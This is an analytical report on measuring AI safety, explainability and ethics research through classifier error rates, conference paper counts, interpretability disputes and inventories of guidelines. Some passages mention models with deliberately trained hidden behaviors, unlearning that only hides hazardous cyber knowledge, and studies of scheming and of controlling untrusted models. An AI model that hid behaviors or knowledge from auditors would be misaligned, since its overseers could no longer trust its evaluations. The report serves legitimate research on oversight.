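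2. The team developed 83 rules. Most of them match words or dates, and 14 depend on groups of articles with similar wording.
3. The combined output of the rules supplied approximate labels for the training data, which came from the hand-labeled articles and 15,000 unlabeled ones.
4. The team trained a statistical classifier on these approximate labels and tested it against the staff's own.

In the test, staff judged that 73.1% of the articles the classifier selected were about safety, and the classifier found 79.8% of all the articles they judged to be about safety. These results are respectable, given that the human readers disagreed about one article in four.

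ETO doesn't list its classifier's false positive rate, but the rate can be estimated from its other scores. One of them, 82.5%, is the average of the classifier's F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for safety articles and for all others. That average fits the other figures only if about 31% of the test articles were about safety and the classifier wrongly labeled about 13% of the rest as safety articles.

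A false positive rate of 13% can't hold for AI research as a whole. According to the formula, the observed share can't be lower than the false positive rate unless recall is even lower, and ETO's observed share is 2%. The classifier must make mistakes far less often on the millions of articles about topics like crop yields or speech recognition than it did in the test. This makes sense because ETO gathered its test articles from places where safety research was likely, and those that didn't qualify as safety research were often borderline.

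The test result therefore can't be used to correct the 2%. If recall is 79.8% everywhere, the true share would be 2.5% with a false positive rate of zero, 1.9% with a rate of 0.5%, and 1.3% with a rate of 1%. Nobody has measured which of these rates is right. An estimate of about 2% is good enough to show that safety, even broadly defined, is a small part of AI research, but a slight change in the classifier's errors could move the figure from 2% to 3%. ETO tells users to treat the numbers as estimates and says that the model sometimes produces false positives.

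The number of AI safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but their share of AI research was about 2% in both of the first two editions because the rest of AI research was growing too. The newest figures cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 6,772 safety articles from China as 12% of the total and 11,829 from the United States as 21%, so the total must be about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of English-language AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, so the safety share would be a little under 3%.

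### The shrinking American share

The US share of these articles has almost halved in three editions.

| Period | Safety articles | US share | US articles | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% |

The figures in the top row come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*. The US article counts for the two older editions are the US share multiplied by the total, and the newest total is the estimate above.

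Because each period overlaps the next by five years, readers can check whether the decline is real. Moving from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 removes the articles of 2018 and adds those of 2024. The US count fell by about 1,700, so if nothing else had changed, American researchers would have published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. But the newest edition shows US output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Unless US output was exceptionally high in 2018, which nothing suggests, ETO's data or method must have changed.

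ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new process for matching authors to institutions and countries, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. ETO warned that some counts would fall as a result. It also removed data from Web of Science, a commercial database, which reduced its publications by about 7%, though it found the loss fairly even across regions and fields. The newest edition uses the revised data.

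The fall in the US share from 40% to 30% is harder to explain. The total rose by 15,000 articles and the US count by only 1,500, so the United States would have supplied a tenth of the increase after supplying 40% of earlier articles. China's share stayed at 12%, and Europe's slipped from 19% to 18%. The ten points the United States lost must have gone to other countries or to articles with no known country, which ETO includes in the total when it calculates shares.

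Many articles seem to have no country recorded. In the newest edition, the ten leading countries have 31,796 articles between them, with some joint papers counted under two countries, so at least 24,000 of the 56,000 articles are not listed under any of the ten. Japan, in tenth place, has 931 articles, so at least 26 more countries would have to publish nearly as much as Japan to account for the remainder. More likely, a large fraction of the articles has no country recorded. If that were true of a third of all the articles, the US share of the rest would be 32%, not 21%.

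Some of the decline is probably real. US output grew more slowly from 2019 to 2024 than that of any other country in the top ten, while China's grew by 365%. But the three percentages don't form a consistent time series, so a chart of them would mostly show changes in ETO's records.

### Three conferences and a language model

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight language model, to sort every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by its title and abstract. Each paper went into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. "Safety" here means research on frontier systems and on AI that pursues the wrong goals. The lender's paper would be counted under ethics and fairness instead, although ETO's definition of safety includes it.

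In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a similarly narrow definition and a newer DeepSeek model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including these three. The model then judged how central safety was to each of the 3,172 candidate papers, and the researchers dropped the 990 in which it was a minor topic. The table compares their shares with those from the blog post.

| Year | Safety papers | All papers at the three conferences | Share | Silva and Oduro's share |
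|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% | – |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% | – |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% | – |

The figures for 2026 leave out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.

The share rose 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but that multiple depends on the model having labeled only nine papers from 2019 as safety research. If it had labeled nine more, the rise would have been 12.5-fold. The rise is 12-fold if measured from 2020. The jump between 2023 and 2024 is better supported, since the share more than doubled in both counts.

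The low starting point limits the false positive rate, because the observed share can't be lower than that rate. In 2019, the model can have wrongly selected at most 0.3% of the other papers, so its count doesn't have the large base of mistakes that flattened the trend in the worked example.

The rate may have risen since then. Many more papers now deal with chatbots, and their abstracts often mention alignment or harmful outputs even when the aim is to make the chatbot more useful. The 457 papers on alignment training, about a fifth of the total, seem the most likely to include such cases. The blog post includes the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can check for these, but it doesn't report precision or recall.

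Silva and Oduro also repeated both rounds on samples with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics research, and on 85% about whether the subject was central or a side note. Much of the agreement on the second question would have happened by chance, because most papers pass that test. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance, was only 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement). A human settled the 34 disagreements on this question and sided with the original model in 29. The models are therefore much more reliable at identifying papers that touch on safety than at judging whether safety is the main subject.

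The two series match closely, which is encouraging, but they aren't fully independent. Both projects used DeepSeek models and similar lists of subjects, so they could share some errors.

Even with the narrow definition, few papers are about the catastrophes people often associate with AI safety. In the blog post's count, interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 of the 2,328 papers. Only 101 are about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling untrusted models. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers on those four subjects out of 2,182.

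The conference counts also miss much safety research, because safety researchers often publish in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. If a research group starts submitting to NeurIPS what it used to post online, the count rises without any new research. But most of the growth seems to have come from outside the established safety organizations. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to an organization or funder on the blog post's list of those working on safety, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was available.

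### A flat 8% and a 25-fold rise

Stanford HAI says that responsible AI has stayed at about 8% of accepted papers since 2019 at conferences that include these same three. Both findings could be correct, because the AI Index counts papers on fairness, privacy, explainability and security as well as safety. In 2019, narrowly defined safety papers made up 0.3% of the three conferences, so almost everything in the Index's 8% must have been about something else, such as attacks on image classifiers or fairness in ordinary prediction models. Using the Index's share to track the narrower field would be equivalent to using a search with a false positive rate of nearly 8%.

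That explains why the two levels differed so much in 2019, but it doesn't fully explain the flat line. If one part of a total grows by several percentage points and the total doesn't change, either the other parts shrank or the count missed some of the growth.

Silva and Oduro's figures suggest that the Index missed much of this research. At the seven general AI and language-technology conferences in their study, safety papers were 6.4% of the total in 2025 and ethics papers, which include fairness and privacy, were 4.2%. No paper is in both classes, so together they make up 10.6%, which is already more than 8%. The Index also counts explainability research on ordinary models, which Silva and Oduro put in a separate class. The conferences aren't quite the same, but the gap is hard to explain unless the Index's keywords, which don't include "alignment", for example, miss many of the newer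 papers.

The two effects probably worked together. If the keywords caught half of the narrow safety papers in 2025, those papers would have contributed about 3 percentage points to the Index's share. The total would then have stayed near 8% if the other topics' share fell from 7.7% to about 5%. That share could have fallen without any drop in the number of papers on those topics, since the conferences accepted more than four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019.

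Of the two findings, the rise is better supported. Two teams found nearly the same increase, and the safety and ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's study together went from 5.1% of all papers in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, so even a broad count should have gone up. The flat line depends on a fixed list of keywords and on shares that, in 2023, differed fourfold between ICML and NeurIPS. (The blog post's 8.3% for 2026 is close to the Index's 8% by coincidence. Many of the papers behind the two figures are different.)

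### Where ethics ends and safety begins

Anyone making one of these counts has to decide how to classify a paper on, for example, racial bias in a chatbot. It could be ethics, safety or both, and the usual rules lead to different classifications.

One way to classify papers is by their source. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics group includes every paper from AIES and FAccT, the two main conferences on AI ethics. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, so the safety group combines 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from individual researchers and research organizations, including Anthropic, DeepMind and RAND. The safety group excludes papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids, and papers on "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer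 approach that brings social science into the field.

The two groups are almost the same size because of how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected them, so their sizes don't show how much research each field produces. The source rule also leaves out most ethics research, since 66% of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's data appeared at general AI and language-technology conferences. A paper on the lender's method would be in the ethics group if it appeared at FAccT but not if it appeared at ICML.

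The comparison is more informative about content. One of the researchers read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy, drawing on the lists for both fields. Some categories belonged almost entirely to one side:

| | Mostly in ethics papers | Mostly in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Having no way to challenge an automated decision, data collection without consent, algorithmic management at work | Agents that tamper with their own reward signal, systems that improve themselves, misleading chains of reasoning |
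| Methods | Participatory research with the people affected | Tracing the internal circuits of neural networks, monitoring a model's written reasoning |

Ethics and safety researchers also share concerns about systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, though their reasons can differ. Ethics researchers tend to treat explanations as a way to hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers tend to treat them as a way to prevent the failure. A count of explainability research would include both kinds of paper, and it would be hard to justify assigning the whole subject to one field.

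The safety papers have also become more similar to the ethics papers, according to a numerical comparison of the texts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two fields may be converging, but point out that AI writing tools may just be making all abstracts sound alike.

Another rule classifies papers by their vocabulary. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and searched for them in 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. A language model removed the irrelevant matches, leaving 6,442 papers. Those with only safety keywords were "pure safety" (2,874), those with only ethics keywords were "pure ethics" (2,959), and the other 609 were mixed. Under this rule, a single keyword can change a paper's category. A paper with ten safety keywords and one ethics keyword is mixed, but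 removing the ethics keyword from its abstract would make it pure safety.

Roytburg and Miller use a broader definition of safety than Silva and Oduro, one that includes robustness and explainability. Even so, pure safety papers make up 2.8% of their collection, compared with 3.1% in Silva and Oduro's study, because the two studies searched different papers. Roytburg and Miller's collection includes workshop papers but lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. In Silva and Oduro's count, 2025 had by far the most safety papers of any year.

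Silva and Oduro classify papers by their main concern. The language model had to assign each paper to one class, and its instructions were to put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a frontier safety problem. Silva and Oduro call these definitions "a design choice", and the choice matters for their main argument, that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities, and only eight mention race. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to the definitions, because the instructions put most research on racial bias under ethics.

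To get around the problem, Silva and Oduro also recorded the words each abstract used for the harm, regardless of its class. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described racial harm in terms of safety. The other 251 include studies of safety measures, such as toxic-language filters and alignment training, which found that these measures harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers present their work as ethics research. A count of safety papers that follows this division between safety and ethics would include a paper on a new toxicity filter but could leave out a study showing which users the filter harms.

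## Counting explainability papers and testing whether they explain

The AI Index counted 89 papers on transparency and explainability in 2019, 393 in 2023, 355 in 2024 and 405 in 2025. The count rose by only 3% from 2023 to 2025, while the count of all responsible AI papers rose by 53%. Most of this apparent stall in explainability research comes from one conference. Even an exact count would be a poor measure of progress, because many of these papers never test whether their explanations are correct or help anyone.

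### Where the 2024 fall came from

In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI broke each topic down by conference.

| Year | All six conferences | NeurIPS | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 89 | 39 | 50 |
| 2020 | 134 | 54 | 80 |
| 2021 | 189 | 63 | 126 |
| 2022 | 231 | 89 | 142 |
| 2023 | 393 | 183 | 210 |
| 2024 | 355 | 83 | 272 |

NeurIPS had 100 fewer explainability papers in 2024 than in 2023, while the other five conferences had 62 more. The total for all six had risen by 162 papers in 2023, and NeurIPS accounted for 94 of them. Without NeurIPS, the count rises every year and grows 5.4-fold between 2019 and 2024, compared with 4.0-fold for all six conferences.

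NeurIPS's count of explainability papers doubled in 2023 and fell by more than half in 2024, but as with privacy, the amount of research probably didn't change that much. The security count rose in 2024 while the privacy and explainability counts fell, so the people checking the papers may have put some of them under a different topic. That can't fully explain the drop, because the share of NeurIPS papers counted as responsible AI also fell that year. The same pattern would appear if the checkers had been more lenient in 2023 with papers that matched broad keywords such as "causality", but there isn't enough detail in the published figures to confirm this.

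If the 2023 figure is too high, 2022 is a better starting point. From 2022 to 2025, the explainability count rose by 75% and the count of all responsible AI papers by 119%. Explainability research has therefore kept growing, though more slowly than research on fairness or security. Stanford HAI doesn't break the topics down by conference in the 2026 edition, so it isn't clear whether the rise in 2025 came from NeurIPS or from the other conferences.

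### What an explanation has to do

A paper that introduces a method for explaining a system's outputs should show that the explanations are faithful, meaning they match what the model computed. It should also show that they are useful, meaning they help someone with a task such as correcting an error or contesting a decision.

Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postal code, but the explanation she gets names her income. The explanation is plausible, and she may well accept it, but it is unfaithful. She could spend a year raising her income and still be refused. A printout of every number in the model would be faithful, but it wouldn't help her understand the decision.

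Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, argue that researchers should test faithfulness and plausibility separately. When an explanation looks absurd, nobody can tell just by looking at it whether the explanation method is broken or the explanation accurately describes a model that learned something absurd.

A common test of faithfulness is to delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see how far the output moves. Suppose the lender's model computes

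score = 0.1 × income + 0.9 × postal code rating

and the applicant has a value of 1 for both. Deleting her income lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.9, and deleting the postal code lowers it to 0.1. An explanation that ranks income first fails the test.

Testing usefulness takes more work. Nauta and colleagues describe three levels of testing, taken from earlier work by Doshi-Velez and Kim. At the most demanding level, the intended users try the explanations in their real work. For example, loan officers could review 100 of the model's decisions, half of them with explanations, while researchers record how many of the model's mistakes they catch. Asking the officers whether they like the explanations would be a poor substitute, since people can like an explanation that is wrong. A less demanding study gives members of the public a simplified version of the task. The least demanding tests involve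 no people and compute a stand-in for usefulness, such as the length of the explanation.

### The 2018 sanity checks

Saliency maps show why faithfulness needs its own test. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. By 2018 researchers had many methods for drawing these maps, and they often judged the results by eye. If a classifier labeled a picture as a bird and the map highlighted the bird, the method seemed to work.

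Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two simple checks:

- **Randomizing the model.** They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change.
- **Randomizing the labels.** They trained a network on the same kind of images after shuffling the labels. It memorized more than 95% of its training examples but could only guess on new images. Its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

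The simplest kind of map shows the gradient, which is how much the classifier's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. For a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). Changing the weights therefore changes the explanation, as it should. Several more complex methods were worse at reflecting changes in the weights.

| Method | How it draws the map | Result |
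|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Drops negative gradients on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Failed |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Multiply gradients by the image itself | Mixed |

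Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in any picture without using a classifier. People had trusted the maps because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird".

The methods with mixed results can mislead people who judge them by eye. After randomization, the pattern of positive and negative values bore almost no relation to the original, but the bird was still visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. In pictures of handwritten digits, where the background has a value of zero, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, whatever the network has learned.

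Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example. If someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and the explanations didn't change, those explanations couldn't have shown anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Passing the checks doesn't prove that a map is faithful. Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the model's weights necessary but not sufficient, since a map can change and still be wrong. The result can also depend on how researchers compare the maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some numerical measures distinguished between maps that looked very similar. Still, the checks are easy to run, and researchers continue to use them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a new image classifier and repeats the layer-by-layer randomization on its maps, using two correlation measures.

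The checks also changed the value of earlier work. A 2016 paper that used Guided Backpropagation to show what a classifier had learned became much weaker evidence in October 2018, but it still counted as one explainability paper.

### How many papers run such tests

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method, and read how each of the 312 had evaluated it:

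- 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing.
- 58% included some quantitative evaluation.
- 22% included a user study. Experts in the relevant field took part in 23% of these studies, so only about 5% of all the papers had tested a method with them.

The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, but the share with a user study stayed at around 20%.

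The 58% is less reassuring than it looks because many of the quantitative tests measured plausibility. Nauta and colleagues list about 60 papers that compared explanations with what people who know the subject would expect, about 30 that deleted inputs one by one, and only five that randomized the model's weights. The randomization check appeared near the end of the period and doesn't suit every kind of explanation. A map that outlines the bird would match human expectations well even if an edge detector had drawn it.

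If the same rates applied to the AI Index's 405 papers from 2025, about 130 would rely on selected examples and about 90 would include a user study. Both are rough guesses, because the rates are old and the Index's category also includes transparency papers that don't propose any explanation method.

A later audit produced a far lower figure for user studies. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of scholarly literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off-topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had evaluated a method with people.

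The 128 is a real count, but the 0.7% is only a lower limit. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" isn't on the list, so an abstract that mentions a "user study" doesn't match unless it also contains one of the other phrases. The search also misses abstracts that mention only "40 participants" and papers that describe their experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues don't report checking a sample of the roughly 18,000 papers that the second search left out, so the search's recall is unknown.

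The rates in the two audits differ about thirtyfold. If 22% of the 18,254 papers had a user study, there would be about 4,000 of them, and the search would have found only about 3%. The search may have missed fewer than that, because the two collections differ. Nauta and colleagues looked only at papers that introduced a method at a leading conference, while the Scopus collection is much broader, so its true rate could be well below 22%. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would put the rate at only 7%. The "fewer than 1%" in their paper's title is not established, but both audits support the weaker claim that most explainability papers don't test their explanations on people.

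The user studies vary in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers don't report how many people took part. Many studies recruited students to stand in for doctors, pilots or security experts, and some had only two or three experts. Some only asked participants whether an output was explainable, or had them compare the new method with an obviously bad explanation. A paper with a study like that would be counted as validated, even though the study wouldn't show that the explanations helped anyone do a task better.

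### Methods that may not need a user study

A reasonable reply to both audits is that some explanations aren't for ordinary users. An engineer may want to know why a model fails on certain inputs, and an auditor may want to know whether a company trained hidden behavior into it. Suh and colleagues accept that research on a system's mechanisms, or on explanations used for scientific discovery, may not need broad testing with people, because experts can check the findings directly. But they suspect such work is a small minority of the field.

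It may be a larger minority at the conferences the AI Index covers. Interpretability was the largest subject in the language-model count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and much of that research is about how models work internally and isn't meant for a loan applicant.

The wrong methods can also score well in user studies. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who argue that participants prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, which puts a method at a disadvantage if it accurately shows a network working in a strange way. Participants would probably have rated the edge-like saliency maps highly.

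These are good arguments against requiring a user study from every paper, but papers still need to test their methods. Even a tool for engineers has to be faithful, and its developers can test its usefulness by comparing it with a simpler tool on a task such as detecting harmful text.

### Sparse autoencoders and single neurons

That kind of comparison has become central to a dispute over how to study the inner workings of language models. A neural network is made of neurons, units that each turn their inputs into a single number. A neuron fires when its number is far enough from zero to affect the output. A researcher could explain an output by listing the neurons that fired if each neuron represented one concept, but some neurons respond to several. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

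The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and that these patterns overlap. If that is right, individual neurons are the wrong thing to read. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns. It is a second network that learns to describe the first one's internal activity, x, as a sum of learned patterns:

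x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each pattern d is a "feature", and each a is that feature's strength on a particular piece of text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of x but penalizes using many features at once, so most strengths are zero. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that this sparsity is meant to produce features that people can interpret. In one early experiment, a sparse autoencoder turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for Hebrew text and DNA sequences. A person who rated both without knowing which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

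A readable feature may still not be useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tried using the autoencoders' features to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity with labeled examples, did better, especially on prompts unlike those in the training data.

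The result counts against using sparse autoencoders for detection when labeled examples are available. They may still reveal something nobody was looking for, which a probe can't do because it finds only what someone has thought to label. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary findings, still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

Other researchers began to question whether the extra network was necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do, so a researcher who reads the neurons directly doesn't have more components to examine.

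In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that the field had misread its most famous evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata found that 99–100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. The confusion therefore came from the old design and weak tools for studying it, not from superposition. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative values are counted separately.

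*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, suggests something similar. It examines both what makes each neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

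The "John" neuron looks like a confusing mixture when judged by its inputs but has a clear function when judged by its output, so the conclusion depends heavily on which one is measured. The 1% figure covers only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, and a neuron could still have different functions at different times.

Critics have focused on how widely the findings apply. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word). Keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the tested parts of the model and switching off the rest raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this result came from a single model, and ran a similar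 test on 23 others, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error.

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, which seems to support Goodfire. But the number needed per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. For someone trying to explain an output, the number matters more than the share, because each neuron is another thing to read. The result measures how many neurons a model needs, not what each one does, so it doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job.

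The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that an original purpose of this research was to explain and anticipate unexpected behavior. A neuron could have one function in ordinary text and another in rare cases, which may be the cases an auditor cares about. Tigges and colleagues describe one that is mostly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

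### Putting neurons to work

The evidence on whether neurons are useful is mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons with other tools on several safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also lost to this kind of classifier at Google DeepMind, so neurons don't overcome that shortcoming on this task. They do have the advantage of needing no extra training or labels.

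Neurons worked better for other tasks. Steering a model's behavior with them worked about as well as with trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had deliberately altered.

One test used WMDP-cyber, a set of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Developes use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget this knowledge, and a lower score suggests that they have succeeded. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to see how the methods lowered the score, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This finding has a practical benefit that doesn't require a user study to show, because a developer who relied on the score alone could release a model that still contains the hazardous knowledge.

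Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on breaking models down completely into understandable parts. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for problems that don't appear in their written reasoning.

The dispute over neurons affects the value of papers that the AI Index has already counted, but not its figure for 2024, which is 355. Suppose the Index counted a 2024 conference paper on a better way to train sparse autoencoders because its abstract included the word "interpretability". If Cammarata is right, the paper improved a workaround for a problem that was smaller than most researchers believed, and older papers on reading individual neurons deserve more attention than they got. If further tests on large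 models contradict Cammarata, the paper may turn out to be an important step.

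## Counting ethical principles, guidelines and laws

An ethical framework is a document that states principles or guidelines for AI, usually without legal force. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* counted 117 from 2015 to 2020, using an online collection kept by the AI Ethics Lab, a research group in Boston. The number of new documents peaked at 45 in 2018, when IBM, Google and Facebook all issued principles, and did not exceed 28 in any other year.

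A company needs only one set of principles, so the number of new documents drops once most large companies have theirs. The fall after 2018 therefore doesn't mean that organizations lost interest.

The regional totals are less reliable because the chapter gives two versions of them. The main text lists 52 documents for Europe and Central Asia and 41 for North America, but a note in the margin of the same page lists 44 and 30. Both versions list 14 for East Asia and the Pacific, which leaves 10 documents for the rest of the world in the first version and 29 in the second. The chapter doesn't explain the difference, but the chart has a separate category for global documents, so perhaps someone moved 19 documents between that category and the regions where their issuers are based.

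The AI Index interpreted the documents as a sign that organizations were paying attention to AI governance. The count supports that interpretation, but it doesn't show whether the documents changed how anyone builds or uses AI.

### How each inventory chooses its documents

Other groups have compiled their own inventories, with totals from 36 to 200:

- Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, found 84 documents. Each came from an institution, referred to AI or a related idea in its title or description, and took an ethical position.
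- Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 prominent statements of principles in 2020.
- Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 ethical guidelines and governance policies in 2023.
- AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a public list from a Berlin advocacy group, had more than 160 entries in 2020. Its labels include "recommendation" and "voluntary commitment".

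The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI policies that is broader still. It includes national strategies and funding programs, so its total can't be compared with a count of ethical principles.

These totals can't form a time series either. Fjeld's team published after Jobin's but included fewer than half as many documents, because it selected prominent examples instead of trying to find them all.

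Even a team that tries to find every AI ethics document has to decide when to stop looking. No scholarly database indexes these documents, so Jobin and colleagues assembled their list by hand. They took 27 from existing lists, found 28 through six Google searches, checking up to 200 results for each, and found another 17 through references in the documents they already had. They came across the last 12 while analyzing the rest, and stopped searching on April 23, 2019.

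Jobin and colleagues also read only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Their list has four documents from Japan but none from China, and none from any single country in Africa or South America. Some of those places may have had no guidelines, but the search would have left out an untranslated Chinese guideline however important it was. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have favored English-language results.

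Inventories can also differ on where a document comes from. Jobin and colleagues list principles from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, under the United Kingdom, while AlgorithmWatch lists a DeepMind document under the United States. Either choice is defensible, but a few dozen decisions like this could change a ranking of countries.

### Revised and withdrawn documents

The IEEE, a professional association for engineers, has published several versions of a text called *Ethically Aligned Design*. Jobin and colleagues count two of them, "version 2" and the later "First Edition". Thilo Hagendorff's comparison of guidelines, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), also lists two, from 2016 and 2019. Together, the two papers count three versions of the text as separate documents.

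It isn't always clear what counts as a revision. The list of 84 also includes three reports from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. These are separate reports with new material, so counting all three makes sense for measuring how much people have written, but AI Now should count only once in a measure of how many organizations have taken a position.

A running total of published documents never falls, even if an issuer deletes a document or removes its most important promise. Google's principles still count as one of the 84 documents on the list, even though in February 2025 the company dropped its original pledge not to build AI for weapons.

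Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes the AI Index's count of laws as a running total of enactments, so a law would still count after its repeal. Counting only the laws in force would mean rechecking every entry each year, which is much more work than adding new ones.

### Shared words with different meanings

Inventories also count how often each principle appears. Jobin and colleagues tagged the relevant passages in all 84 documents and sorted the tags into eleven principles. These are seven of them:

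| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas included |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, communication, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Equality, lack of bias, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | Personal or private information |
| Trust | 28 | Trust |
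| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

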